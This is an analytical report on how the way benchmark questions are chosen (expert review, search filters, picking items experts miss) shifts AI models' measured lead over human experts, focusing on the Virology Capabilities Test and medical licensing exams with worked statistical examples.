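# How question selection affects the measured lead of AI models over experts in troubleshooting tests

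## How a troubleshooting test is built and compared with experts

Troubleshooting tests measure how well an AI model can work out why technical work failed. Each question describes a procedure that went wrong, most often in a laboratory, and asks for the cause or the fix. Test makers also give the questions to human experts, because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Models now score higher than the experts on several of these tests.

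The best-known result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions that two nonprofits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, published in April 2025. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole set and beat 94% of the experts on the matched questions. These figures come from SecureBio's own account of the project, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

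Contributors wrote questions about laboratory problems they thought worth asking about, other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer with a web search. The questions are therefore not a random sample of what goes wrong in laboratories. Each of these choices could widen or narrow the measured gap between models and experts, so the gap reflects both diagnostic skill and question selection, and separating the two takes some care.

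### What a troubleshooting question asks

In an invented example, a student extracts DNA from garden soil and runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to show as a band on a gel. The soil sample gives no band, but a control with pure bacterial DNA gives a strong one. When the student adds a little of the soil extract to the control, the control's band disappears too. What went wrong, and what should the student try next?

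The strong control band means the chemicals and the machine work. The vanishing band means something in the soil extract blocks the reaction, probably humic acids, which often survive extraction and inhibit the copying enzyme. The remedy is to dilute the extract or clean it again. A student who looked only at the empty lane would suspect too little DNA and add more extract, which would make the problem worse. In most troubleshooting, several causes could produce the same symptom, and the skill lies in seeing which detail rules out the others.

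SecureBio uses a multiple-response format, in which the answerer must select all the correct statements from a list. If the PCR question came with five statements, each true or false, random guessing would produce the right combination about 3% of the time (1 in 32). A score of 22.1% is well above guessing in this format, though it would be below guessing on a four-option exam.

Safety evaluators like such questions because the skill is *dual-use*, meaning that advice for fixing a vaccine experiment could also fix a harmful one. Lack of access to an experienced colleague has long been one of the barriers to misuse, and a model that gives the same advice lowers it. Older biology tests mostly check textbook facts, and models have scored near the maximum on many of them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025), writing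 for the research institute Epoch AI, looked at how eight AI companies test for biological risk. Question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and the VCT was among the three most common. Ho and Berg judged it substantially more informative than the other two, partly because it targets *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by doing the work and seldom write down.

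The VCT has kept that standing. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, a review of the organisation's year, write that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI cite SecureBio's evaluations in their model cards (documents in which developers report how they tested a model) or risk frameworks.

### How SecureBio built the VCT

SecureBio chose the test's subject before anyone wrote a question, and that choice limited which faults the test could include. The test covers virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. It leaves out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. The PCR example above would therefore fall outside the test, though failed PCRs are surely among the most common problems in any laboratory that handles DNA.

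SecureBio then recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience (the average was just under six years), some by email and many through conversations at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. Of these, 68 contributed more than 500 questions in total from their own laboratory work. An *item* is one question with its answer key, and a test's *item pool* is all the questions written for it before any are removed.

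An item pool is far from a random sample of faults, because contributors submit only faults they remember and think are worth writing up. A pump that nobody switched on is a common fault, but no engineer would submit it to a test of expertise. SecureBio also wanted questions that were important for competent work and hard to answer by searching, and contributors who know that will leave out the easy ones. In SecureBio's words, the test covers the problems on which virologists think a person is "most likely to fail without experienced guidance".

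Contributors were choosing questions that they expected someone to fail, apparently someone without guidance. Experienced people also lack guidance outside the few techniques they use every week. SecureBio's writer recalls from a PhD in virology that solving a problem often meant asking several colleagues, each of whom had spent years on variants of one technique. Many working virologists would fail a problem that requires a particular colleague's experience. So contributors probably tended to write questions that are hard for experts, even though no rule required it.

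Other experts then checked the answers and edited the questions in a double-blind review, in which neither the author nor the reviewer knows who the other is. A *validator* is anyone who answers or reviews an item while the test is being built, and what validators let through depends on their instructions. Here they were asked to verify, so a question was unlikely to survive if other virologists would not endorse its answer. This selects for questions on which experts agree, which affects who finds the answer key easy to match.

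The last step was the *search filter*. Non-experts tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. The PCR question would be removed at this step even if its subject were allowed, because someone searching for "soil" and "no band" would find inhibitors as the cause within a few minutes.

After review, editing and the search filter, 322 questions remained, 221 with an image and 101 with text alone. The pool had more than 500 questions, so these steps removed at least 178, or over a third. SecureBio gives only a combined total, so the number each step removed is unknown.

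By SecureBio's account, no step removed a question because an expert had answered it correctly or kept one because an expert had missed it. The search filter selects questions that non-experts failed, and peer review selects for answers that experts accept. The contributors' choice of what to write comes closest to selecting on expert failure, but they were guessing at difficulty rather than using recorded wrong answers. This is an important point in the VCT's favour, because keeping the questions that experts missed would build a low expert score into the test.

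The search filter can lower the experts' score, because it removes questions that a layperson can solve by searching, and experts can solve most of those too. The models would have solved many of them as well, so the effect on the gap depends on whether the experts or the models lose more marks.

### How the experts took the test

The *expert baseline* is the human experts' score, against which a model's score is compared. SecureBio measured it after the questions were final. Each virologist declared areas of expertise and received a subset of questions that matched them. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the week of the release, adds that the experts had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. This makes it a *fresh baseline*, meaning that the experts' answers were not used to choose the questions. Ho and Berg quote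 the test's authors as saying that the experts could also use the internet.

Matching the questions to each expert's specialty helps the experts, whatever effect the earlier steps had on the comparison. A virologist who answered questions from the whole field would presumably score lower, which would make the models' lead look larger.

The two accounts differ slightly, but not in ways that matter for the comparison. AI Frontiers counts 57 virologists as co-developers and puts o3 at the 95th percentile. SecureBio counts 68 contributors and puts o3 ahead of 94% of experts.

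The *model lead* is the model's score minus the experts' score on the same questions, in percentage points, and it is negative if the experts score higher. From the headline figures, o3's lead appears to be 43.8 − 22.1 = 21.7 points, but that subtraction mixes two sets of questions, because o3 answered all 322 and each expert answered only a subset. The percentile is a cleaner comparison because it uses matched questions, but it shows only how many experts scored below the model, not how far below. Luck also affects the percentile. If an expert answers 25 questions with a 22% chance of getting each one right, chance alone moves their score by about 8 points in either direction (the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 / 25), so luck will determine whether some experts score above or below a model.

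Scores have risen a good deal since 2025. In the table, all rows but the last come from SecureBio's own runs.

| Who answered | VCT score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average on matched subsets | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
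| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | 100% |
| Grok 4.6 (2026), xAI's own figure | 67.4% | not given |

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score from a run without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting the model act as an agent.

The highest score comes from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which reports 67.4% for the model and 65.5% for its predecessor, Grok 4.5, both without the safeguards that xAI applies in its products. xAI does not give the answer format, the scoring rule or an expert baseline with these scores. The 13-point gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore reflect a better model or an easier way of running and marking the test, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone. SecureBio runs the models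 on its public dashboard in identical configurations to avoid this problem. Subtracting the experts' 22.1% from xAI's figure would give a lead of 45 points, but that is not a reliable estimate.

### Two questions about the lead

Whether a model really leads experts on these items is a separate question from whether it leads them in troubleshooting generally. A model could outscore every virologist on the 322 questions of the VCT and still give worse advice than they would on everyday laboratory problems, if the test left those problems out.

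The *selection effect* is the model's lead on the chosen items minus its lead on the wider set of problems they are taken to represent. Suppose engineers collect 500 water pump faults and drop the 200 that anybody could solve with a search. On the remaining 300, a model scores 50% and the engineers 30%, a lead of 20 points. Both score 90% on the 200 dropped faults. Over all 500, the model therefore scores 66% and the engineers 54%, a lead of 12 points, so the selection effect is 20 − 12 = 8 points. This effect arises even though engineers' mistakes played no part in choosing the faults. The selection effect can also be negative. If the model had scored 95% on the dropped faults and the engineers only 60%, the lead over all 500 would be 26 points, and the chosen faults would understate it by 6 points.

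For the VCT, the wider set could be the pool of more than 500 questions or the faults that virologists meet at work. Scores on the discarded questions would show the selection effect for the pool, but SecureBio's headline figures cover only the retained questions. Measuring the effect for faults at work would require a record of what goes wrong in laboratories, including routine problems, and scores on a fair sample of those cases.

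As far as the questions are concerned, there is a strong case that the models' lead is real. The experts worked in their own fields and answered questions they had not written. Models from several companies have also beaten the median virologist since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro became the first to do so, which SecureBio dates to February 2024. The remaining doubt is mostly about the marking. SecureBio noticed a few consistent cases in which models disagreed with the experts' answer key, and it interprets the overall result as a sign that models are good at finding the expert consensus, which individual experts often miss. The experts also worked alone, whereas people usually ask others for help when an experiment fails. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant, made in March 2025, for a study of how a group of experts performs on the VCT. A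 group might well score higher than its average member, which would shrink the models' lead without invalidating the published comparison with individuals.

It is much less clear whether the lead extends to troubleshooting in general, and the usual error margins do not help answer that question. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs of the test. A margin that narrow presumably reflects how much the score varies from run to run. If the 322 questions were a random sample of virology problems, sampling would add a standard error of about 2.8 points (the square root of 0.52 × 0.48 / 322). The questions were not drawn at random, so even that figure understates the uncertainty. Ten times as many questions, written and filtered in the same way, would cut the sampling error to under one point but leave the selection effect unchanged.

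Ho and Berg take a low score on such tests as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but find a high score "highly ambiguous", because question-and-answer tests nearly always leave out complications of real work. Mueller and Donoughe also call it an open question how scores translate into changes in real-world risk, even though their organisation made the VCT and has good reason to favour it. xAI, whose model has the highest score in the table, still concluded from its tests of dual-use knowledge that Grok 4.6 gives only limited help to someone with training. This conclusion deserves less weight than the other two because xAI, as the developer, has an interest in it.

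A 2025 study by Active Site, in which novices did laboratory work with the help of AI models, offers a little evidence of how the models perform in practice. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, later read the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This is far from showing that the lead disappears in practice. The models were older than the ones at the bottom of the table, novices may describe their problems badly, and the summary mentions no expert who advised the same people on the same faults. A model can also be wrong often and still lead experts, as o3 did when it answered more than half of the VCT incorrectly but outscored 94% of the virologists.

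## Choosing questions that experts get wrong

A test maker who wants a hard test can select questions that experts miss. This biases a comparison between models and experts, because the experts' own failures determine which questions are included. SecureBio did not build the VCT this way, but its contributors tried to write questions that people would fail, so the VCT may show a milder form of the same bias.

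The size of the effect depends on whether the items that are hard for experts are also hard for models, and on how many of the experts' wrong answers were due to bad luck.

### When selection changes the lead

Let D be the model lead on a single item, meaning the model's chance of answering it correctly minus the experts' chance, in percentage points. Let S be 1 if the test maker keeps the item and 0 if the test maker drops it. Then:

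E[D | S = 1] − E[D] = Cov(D, S) / P(S = 1)

The left-hand side is the selection effect relative to the item pool. This effect is the average lead on the kept items minus the average lead on all the items written. On the right-hand side, P(S = 1) is the share of items kept, and Cov(D, S) is the *covariance* of the lead and the choice. The covariance is positive if the test maker tends to keep items with a large lead, negative if they tend to drop them, and zero if the choice has nothing to do with the lead.

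Multiplying D by S gives zero for every dropped item, so the average lead on the kept items is E[DS] / P(S = 1). The covariance of D and S is, by definition, E[DS] − E[D] × P(S = 1), and dividing it by P(S = 1) gives the left-hand side.

We can check this with the earlier pump example. The engineers kept 300 of 500 faults, and the model led by 20 points on those and had no lead on the other 200. E[DS] is 0.6 × 20 = 12, and E[D] × P(S = 1) is 12 × 0.6 = 7.2. The covariance is therefore 4.8, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the same 8 points as before.

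A test maker can drop any number of items without distorting the expected lead, as long as the choice doesn't correlate with the lead. The selection effect also equals the correlation between an item's lead (D) and whether it is kept (S), times the standard deviation of D across items, times √((1 − P) / P), where P is the share of items kept. The square-root factor is about 0.8 for a test that keeps 60% of its pool and 3 for a test that keeps 10%, so if the correlation and the spread of leads are the same, the second test distorts the lead almost four times as much.

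### If models fall less than experts do

A test maker might pick items with low *expert accuracy*, the share of a large group of experts who would answer an item correctly. The effect on the model's lead then depends on how far the model's accuracy falls on the same items.

The simplest assumption is that the relationship across items is linear, with model accuracy changing on average by β points for each point of change in expert accuracy. If experts score Δ points lower on the chosen items than on the pool, the model scores βΔ points lower, and its lead grows by (1 − β)Δ. This holds only if selection depends on expert accuracy alone. If the filter also removed items for another reason that affects models, such as how easily a search finds the answer, the formula would need another term.

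Suppose a model and a group of experts both score 60% on the pool, and β is 0.4. The test maker keeps items on which the experts score 25%, so Δ is 35 points. The model's score falls by 0.4 × 35 = 14 points, to 46%, which puts it 21 points ahead of the experts on the test.

The model's score would have fallen as far as the experts' if β were 1, leaving no lead, and would have stayed at 60% if β were 0, leaving a lead of 35 points. β could also exceed 1 if the items that trouble experts trouble models even more, and choosing those items would then shrink the model's lead.

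The final scores in the example, 46% and 25%, are close to o3's 43.8% and the virologists' 22.1% on the VCT, so selection could in principle produce a gap of that size between equally good troubleshooters. The example is no evidence that it did, because nobody outside SecureBio can calculate β for the VCT. The calculation requires the experts' and the models' scores on each item, and SecureBio's account gives only averages.

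*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that test makers should routinely publish item-level data, and lists "underspecified item selection" among the faults that average scores conceal. To show that this is feasible, the paper collects more than 10.7 million model responses to over 160,000 items. The makers of a virology test have an obvious reason to keep its questions private, but a list with two scores for each item and no question text would be enough to estimate β. However, if only a few experts answered each item, random error in the expert scores would make β look smaller than it is.

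### What medical exams suggest about β

Medical exams are the best substitute I know of for the missing data... 

Thousands of people take them, and the examiners record what share answered each item correctly.

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 model configurations (GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models under various settings) on the January 2026 Spanish entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. On the 828 items with complete data, candidates averaged 62.5% and the models 93.2%, a lead of 30.7 points. Across ten groups of items sorted by human accuracy, model accuracy rose by about 0.33 points for each one-point rise in human accuracy, which is an estimate of β.

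They also picked out 147 "trap" items, on which the candidates' most common answer was wrong. Candidates averaged 24.4% on these and the models 79.5%, a lead of 55.1 points. An exam made only of trap items would therefore have a selection effect of about 24 points. The straight-line formula gives a similar figure of 25.5 points, which is (1 − 0.33) times the 38.1-point fall in human accuracy.

These models' scores had little room to vary, which lowers β. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 items correctly. To see whether this ceiling explained the weak match between human and model accuracy, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that were uniformly stronger than the candidates but for which the same items were hard. The simulated correlation was 0.63, and the real one was 0.40. So the ceiling probably explains only part of the mismatch, and the rest comes from different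 items being hard for models and people.

The Spanish candidates were applying for specialty training, so they are a poor stand-in for experienced virologists. Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, used a more expert group, physicians completing their training in anaesthesiology and intensive care. Five models averaged 66.3% on the questions that fewer than half of the physicians answered correctly, and 87.4% on the others. Wojtas and colleagues do not report the physicians' average on each group of questions, so estimating β requires guessing those averages. If they were 35% and 80%, the physicians' average was 45 points lower on the harder group and the models' was 21 points lower, which gives a β of about 0.47.

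Results from a German exam are similar. Kirchberger (2026), in *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, used difficulty ratings that a study platform calculates from its users' answers. GPT-5 Instant's accuracy fell from 98.9% on the easiest items to 78.1% on the hardest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 98.9% to 81.3%. The platform's users almost always solve the easiest items and seldom solve the hardest, so their accuracy must fall much further.

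Some studies find hardly any connection between how difficult questions are for people and how difficult they are for models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on 667 items from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each of which over 300 medical students had answered. More than 90% of the models solved 75.6% of all the items and 70.4% of the third that students found hardest. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT*, which compared six models with final-year medical students on orthopaedics questions, the correlation was close to zero for every model.

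| Exam | Whose answers set the difficulty | Correlation between human and model results |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish specialty entrance exams | Applicants for specialty training | 0.40 |
| Polish anaesthesiology exam | Physicians completing specialty training | 0.36 and 0.35 (two sessions) |
| SAT mathematics | School students | 0.39 |
| USMLE | Medical students | 0.13 |
| Orthopaedics exam | Final-year medical students | −0.06 to 0.03 |

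*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also found mostly weak correlations between human measures of item difficulty and difficulty estimated from the results of thousands of models. This is weaker evidence, because the human measures were stand-ins such as school grade and answer length, not how often people got an item wrong.

But a low correlation does not always mean a low β. For a straight-line fit, β is the correlation multiplied by the spread of model accuracy across items and divided by the spread of expert accuracy. o3 scored only 43.8% on the VCT, which leaves room for a model's accuracy to vary widely between items. If it varied twice as much as the experts', a correlation of 0.4 would give a β of 0.8, and the 35-point fall in the example would create a lead of only 7 points. Based on the exams, β is probably below 1 for the VCT,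 but we can't tell from them whether it is nearer 0.3 or 0.8.

The VCT's contributors were also guessing which problems people would fail, and guessing identifies hard items less reliably than using a record of answers. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) combined several models' difficulty judgments and test answers with features of the items. Its best predictions correlated with real difficulty at 0.447 on USMLE items and 0.494 on items from an exam for physician assistants. If virologists guess about that well, choosing by guesswork would lower expert accuracy a little under half as much as choosing by true difficulty, and the 21-point lead in the example would shrink to about 10. Virologists who remember their own failed experiments may guess better than a model does, though.

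### True difficulty and bad luck

So far, expert accuracy has meant the score of a large group of experts, but test makers can rarely afford that many. They may have two validators for each item, and a validator can misread a word and miss an easy item, or guess a hard one correctly.

Suppose a pool has 200 items. Any expert has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly in one half of the pool and a 40% chance in the other half, so experts score 60% on average. Two validators answer every item independently, and the test maker keeps the items that at least one of them missed. Both validators are right on 64 of the easier items (0.8 × 0.8) and 16 of the harder ones (0.4 × 0.4), so the test maker drops 80 items and keeps 120.

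| | Easier items | Harder items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Kept | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Fresh experts' score on kept items | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Same validators' score on kept items | 44% | 29% | 33% |

New experts score 52% on the kept items, below the 60% that experts score on the full pool, because the kept items are harder on average. Of the 120 kept items, 84 come from the harder half of the pool. But if the test maker reports the two validators' own answers as the expert baseline, experts appear to score only 33%. The validators gave 400 answers on the pool, and 240 were right. Dropping the 80 items that both solved removes 160 right answers and no wrong ones, leaving 80 right answers out of 240.

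The experts' score therefore seems to fall by 27 points, 8 from true difficulty and 19 from luck. The 19 points are an instance of *regression to the mean*. Each result depends on both how hard the item is and the validator's luck that day, so picking the worst results selects items that are hard and also items on which validators were unlucky. When new people answer the same items, the bad luck doesn't carry over as the difficulty does, so scores move back towards the average.

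If a test maker uses a single validator and keeps only the items that person missed, the recorded expert score will be 0%, while new experts would score 50%. Using more validators narrows this gap. If ten validators answer each item and the test maker keeps those that at most six of them solved, the validators score 40% on the kept items and new experts would score 45%. Luck now accounts for about 4 points of the drop in the validators' score. But the drop due to true difficulty grows from 8 points with two validators to about 15 with ten, because ten people identify the hard items more accurately.

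Luck of this kind can mislead careful researchers. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues studied a second version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. The makers of the second version had asked people, usually about ten per photograph, whether they accepted the label, and had chosen new photographs to match the originals' acceptance rate. The new set's rate came out 2 points higher than the old set's. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new people about each photograph, it came out almost 5 points lower. Models had scored 11.7 points worse on the new photographs, but correcting for this bias left only 3.6 of those points unexplained.

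Engstrom and colleagues compare the mistake to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time. The kept coins look rigged until someone flips them again. Luck raised the measurements for the ImageNet photographs and lowered the validators' results on the items they missed, but measuring again corrects both.

### What a fresh baseline removes

If the validators' own answers serve as the expert baseline, the selection effect has two parts:

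measured lead − lead on the pool = (1 − β)Δ + luck

In the example with two validators, Δ is 8 points and luck is 19 points. A model that is exactly as good as the experts on every item (β = 1) scores 52% on the kept items. This is 19 points above the validators but level with fresh experts, so using fresh experts as the baseline removes the whole false lead.

A model that scores 60% on both easier and harder items has a β of 0. It also matches the experts on the pool, but on the kept items it leads the validators by 27 points and fresh experts by 8. Testing more new experts will not remove that 8-point lead, because the kept items are harder for experts but not for the model.

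The VCT has a fresh baseline, so o3's lead over the virologists should contain none of this luck, which could have been the largest distortion. The questions' true difficulty could still distort the lead, by an amount that depends on the unknown β and on how well the contributors guessed.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result with models in place of validators. The researchers removed the items that were easy for one model and tested 18 models on the rest. Almost every model ranked lower when the filtering model was built on the same pretrained network, even though the researchers had trained the tested version separately. New experts may likewise share their training, and therefore their blind spots, with the validators. A new baseline will then measure the new experts' performance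 on the test accurately, but the test will still contain too many questions that fall in those blind spots.

Phang and colleagues also found that the filter favoured items on which human annotators disagreed about the right label. Choosing items that experts miss could have the same side effect. If an item's answer key is wrong, good experts will miss it, and so will new experts tested later.

If a test maker uses the new experts' answers to change the test, for example by dropping the items they found easy, those experts have become validators, and the test needs another group for a fresh baseline.

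### Whether hard questions are the right ones to ask

One reasonable objection is that hard questions are the ones that matter, because people ask for help when they are stuck. SecureBio's writer argues similarly that nobody takes a problem to a supervisor if two minutes of searching would solve it, and that manuals, tutorials and AI models can already get a novice to the point of needing an expert. On this view, an average over all faults would mostly measure how well models solve problems that nobody needs help with.

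Leaving out easy questions doesn't distort a test that is meant to represent problems people get stuck on. That is no reason to leave luck in the expert baseline, though, because two validators can happen to miss a question that people don't usually get stuck on.

The measured lead also depends on whose failures are used to select the questions, because a problem can stop the person asking for help without being hard for the person giving it. Suppose a technician gets stuck on 100 pump faults. An experienced engineer would solve 80 of them. A model would solve 60 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20, for a total of 68, which is 12 points behind the engineer. On a test made from the 20 faults the engineer could not solve, the model scores 40% and the engineer 0%. The test shows the model 40 points ahead, even though the engineer would solve more of the faults the technician needed help with.

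SecureBio said it aimed to fill the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with problems that people fail without experienced guidance. That is closer to choosing questions that less experienced people get wrong than questions that experts get wrong. If the contributors kept to that aim, the VCT inflates the models' measured lead over experts less than a test built from experts' mistakes would.

For someone who is stuck and has no expert to ask, a model's score matters more than its lead. Choosing questions that experts get wrong lowers the score but widens the lead. On the Spanish exams, the models scored 93.2% on all items and 79.5% on the trap items, while their lead grew from 31 points to 55. A reader who took the trap items as typical would underestimate how often the models are right and overestimate how far they are ahead of people.

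## Removing searchable questions and favouring rare faults

A test can favour models even if no expert's mistake influenced which questions it includes. A filter that removes searchable questions, like the VCT's, can change the models' lead because experts look things up as part of their work and because the faults that are easiest to look up tend to be common.

### Who searches, and for how long

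Building a search filter requires deciding who searches, how long they get and what counts as an answer. SecureBio says only that its testers were non-experts with web search. It doesn't say how many tried each question, how long they had, or whether one correct answer was enough to remove it.

These details change which questions the filter removes. A five-minute search removes questions whose answer is on the first page of results, while a full day of searching might remove most questions whose answer is written down anywhere. Lucky guesses can also remove questions, but they wouldn't bias the lead, because luck of this kind has nothing to do with how models and experts compare on an item. They would waste a lot of work, though. On a four-option test, at least one of three searchers guessing blindly would be right on 58% of the items (1 − 0.75³), so a strict filter that drops any item a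 searcher gets right would discard over half the pool by accident.

SecureBio asked its writers for harder questions than its filter required, since the filter checked only that a non-expert would fail. In an FAQ for prospective contributors, apparently to the project that became the VCT, it said that a difficult question asks for information that "isn't easily acquired simply through a web search", or even through a fairly serious literature review by a trained biologist from a different field.

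A later experiment suggests how well the filter worked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film on 60 VCT questions, allowing up to 90 minutes for each question. With ordinary web search and no AI model, they scored 5.1%. Questions in this format have 4 to 10 true-or-false statements, so blind guessing would succeed between 0.1% and 6% of the time, and searching may have helped the novices very little. Expert virologists scored 22.2% with only 15 to 30 minutes per question, using any resource except AI models and colleagues.

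So the VCT's questions are too hard for laypeople with a search engine. A microbiologist from a neighbouring field would be a harder test, because they would know which search terms to use. Zhang and colleagues did not test such people, so their result doesn't show whether the questions meet the stricter standard that SecureBio set for its writers.

### What survives the filter

Some of the surviving questions depend on tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer can hear whether a rattling pump is drawing in air or has a worn bearing, but nobody can learn to hear the difference from a manual that only mentions both faults. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (2025) describes a test meant to include questions like this. Answering its tacit-knowledge questions requires knowing people in the field or tracking down whoever wrote the relevant papers, and only people who have tried the protocol know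 the answers to its troubleshooting questions.

Other questions that pass the filter have published answers that are hard to find. Suppose a PCR keeps failing because one brand of plastic tube releases a chemical that weakens the reaction, and the only public mention is an old forum post. A search for "PCR no band" won't find the post, because the searcher would have to suspect the tubes first. This question passes the filter, as the pump question does, but anyone who had read the post could answer it without lab experience.

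A question can also pass a search filter because it leaves out something the answerer needs. If the description of a failed PCR omits the temperature settings, two explanations may fit equally well, and no search will reveal which one the author had in mind. Filtering raises the share of such items. Suppose 10 of 100 items are underspecified, and the filter removes 40% of the sound items but none of the underspecified ones. That leaves 54 sound items and 10 underspecified ones, so the underspecified share rises from 10% to about 16%. Peer reviewers should catch some of the underspecified items.

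The filter shows only that the searcher failed to answer a question. The question may have required hands-on experience or wide reading, or it may have been badly written. A model could beat experts on the first two kinds of question for quite different reasons.

### How the filter can widen the lead

Experts don't memorise everything, but a good engineer who forgets a valve setting knows which manual to check. Suppose a test maker has 100 questions about pump faults, and the answers to half of them are easy to find online. The model being tested has no web access.

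| | 50 searchable faults | 50 other faults | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, from memory | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Engineer, with search | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Model | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Over all 100 faults, the model leads the engineer who can search by 2.5 points. After the filter removes the searchable half, it leads by 10 points, so the selection effect is 7.5 points. An engineer working only from memory would score 40% with or without the filter. The filter therefore removes exactly the marks the engineer gained by searching, which makes the test close to a closed-book exam even if the rules still allow internet use.

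The model loses marks too, but fewer, because in this example it learned some of the harder answers from scattered text during training. If it could solve only 30% of the unsearchable faults, it would trail the experts by 7.5 points on the full set, and filtering would widen that gap to 10.

SecureBio gives a reason to expect models to keep many of their marks when searchable questions are removed. In its view, models have absorbed fragments from "papers, online forums, and patents" and combined them into something like the advice of hundreds of specialists. If so, the answers to many of the remaining questions are scattered across written sources, and a person with a search engine can't gather the pieces in time.

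The experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this reading. When novices could consult AI models, their VCT score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, higher than the experts' 22.2%. The novices had little or no laboratory experience, so the models must have supplied much of what the questions required in words.

Donoughe wrote the post *When AI outgrows our best scientists* when he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group. He believes that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He bases this on the group's own studies but gives no figures, and he leaves open how much expertise truly can't be written down.

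### Recall or diagnosis

Combining fragments could involve recall, diagnostic skill or both. In the soil PCR example from the start of the report, a person or a model could remember that soil extracts often contain inhibitors and that an inhibitor would spoil the control too. The diagnostic step is using the failed control to conclude that the cause is inhibition rather than a shortage of DNA.

A model that had learned to associate soil and a missing band with humic acids would give the right answer without that step. A test maker could check for this by changing one detail, so that the control keeps its strong band after the student adds soil extract. Inhibition then no longer fits, and too little DNA becomes more likely. Only a model that uses the evidence will change its answer. SecureBio's accounts of the VCT report no paired questions of this kind, though they would take fairly little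 effort to write.

VCT scores may reflect more than stored answers, because a model must judge every statement in a list correctly to get a mark, and one remembered fact will seldom settle all of them. Human experts also reason from remembered facts, so a model's reliance on memory doesn't disqualify its answers. The difference between recalling an answer and reasoning from remembered facts matters most for new faults, where nobody has written the answer down.

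Testing a model on the same questions with and without web access would show how much looking things up contributes to its score. OpenAI's discussion of GPT-5.2 does not include this comparison, but it describes precautions for ProtocolQA, a test that inserts errors into published laboratory protocols. OpenAI let models browse the web but blocked a list of sites, used a classifier to flag cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. Ho and Berg object that a person facing an error in a protocol could simply get the correct version, which makes it unclear what the test measures. All the models OpenAI compared still scored below the median PhD scientist on an open-ended version of the test, so published source material is evidently not enough to give models a lead.

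Rewording questions is another way to look for shallow recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with several questions for each fact. Changing the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing the question did. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order.

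Troubleshooting often means working from a symptom back to its cause, the reverse of the order in a textbook. A textbook explains that humic acids block PCR, while a student reports a blocked PCR and wants to know the cause. If the Wikipedia result also holds for troubleshooting, models that rely on recall should do worse at it than at textbook questions. But Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list of answers. The VCT's usual format also shows the model the correct statements, so it could hide a weakness that would appear when a user describes a problem and asks what went wrong.

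Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the VCT gives the model the information it needs and tests a single reply. The format therefore also leaves out deciding what to check next, which is much of the skill in a workshop or laboratory. It is hard to guess whether the experts or the models would have gained more if the test had included it.

Questions based on unpublished protocols come closer to testing diagnosis. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then introduced mistakes and described the failed results, producing three questions for each of 52 protocols. A model can't have memorised these exact protocols, but it may have read about the mistakes, because errors such as poor mixing cause similar trouble in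 many procedures.

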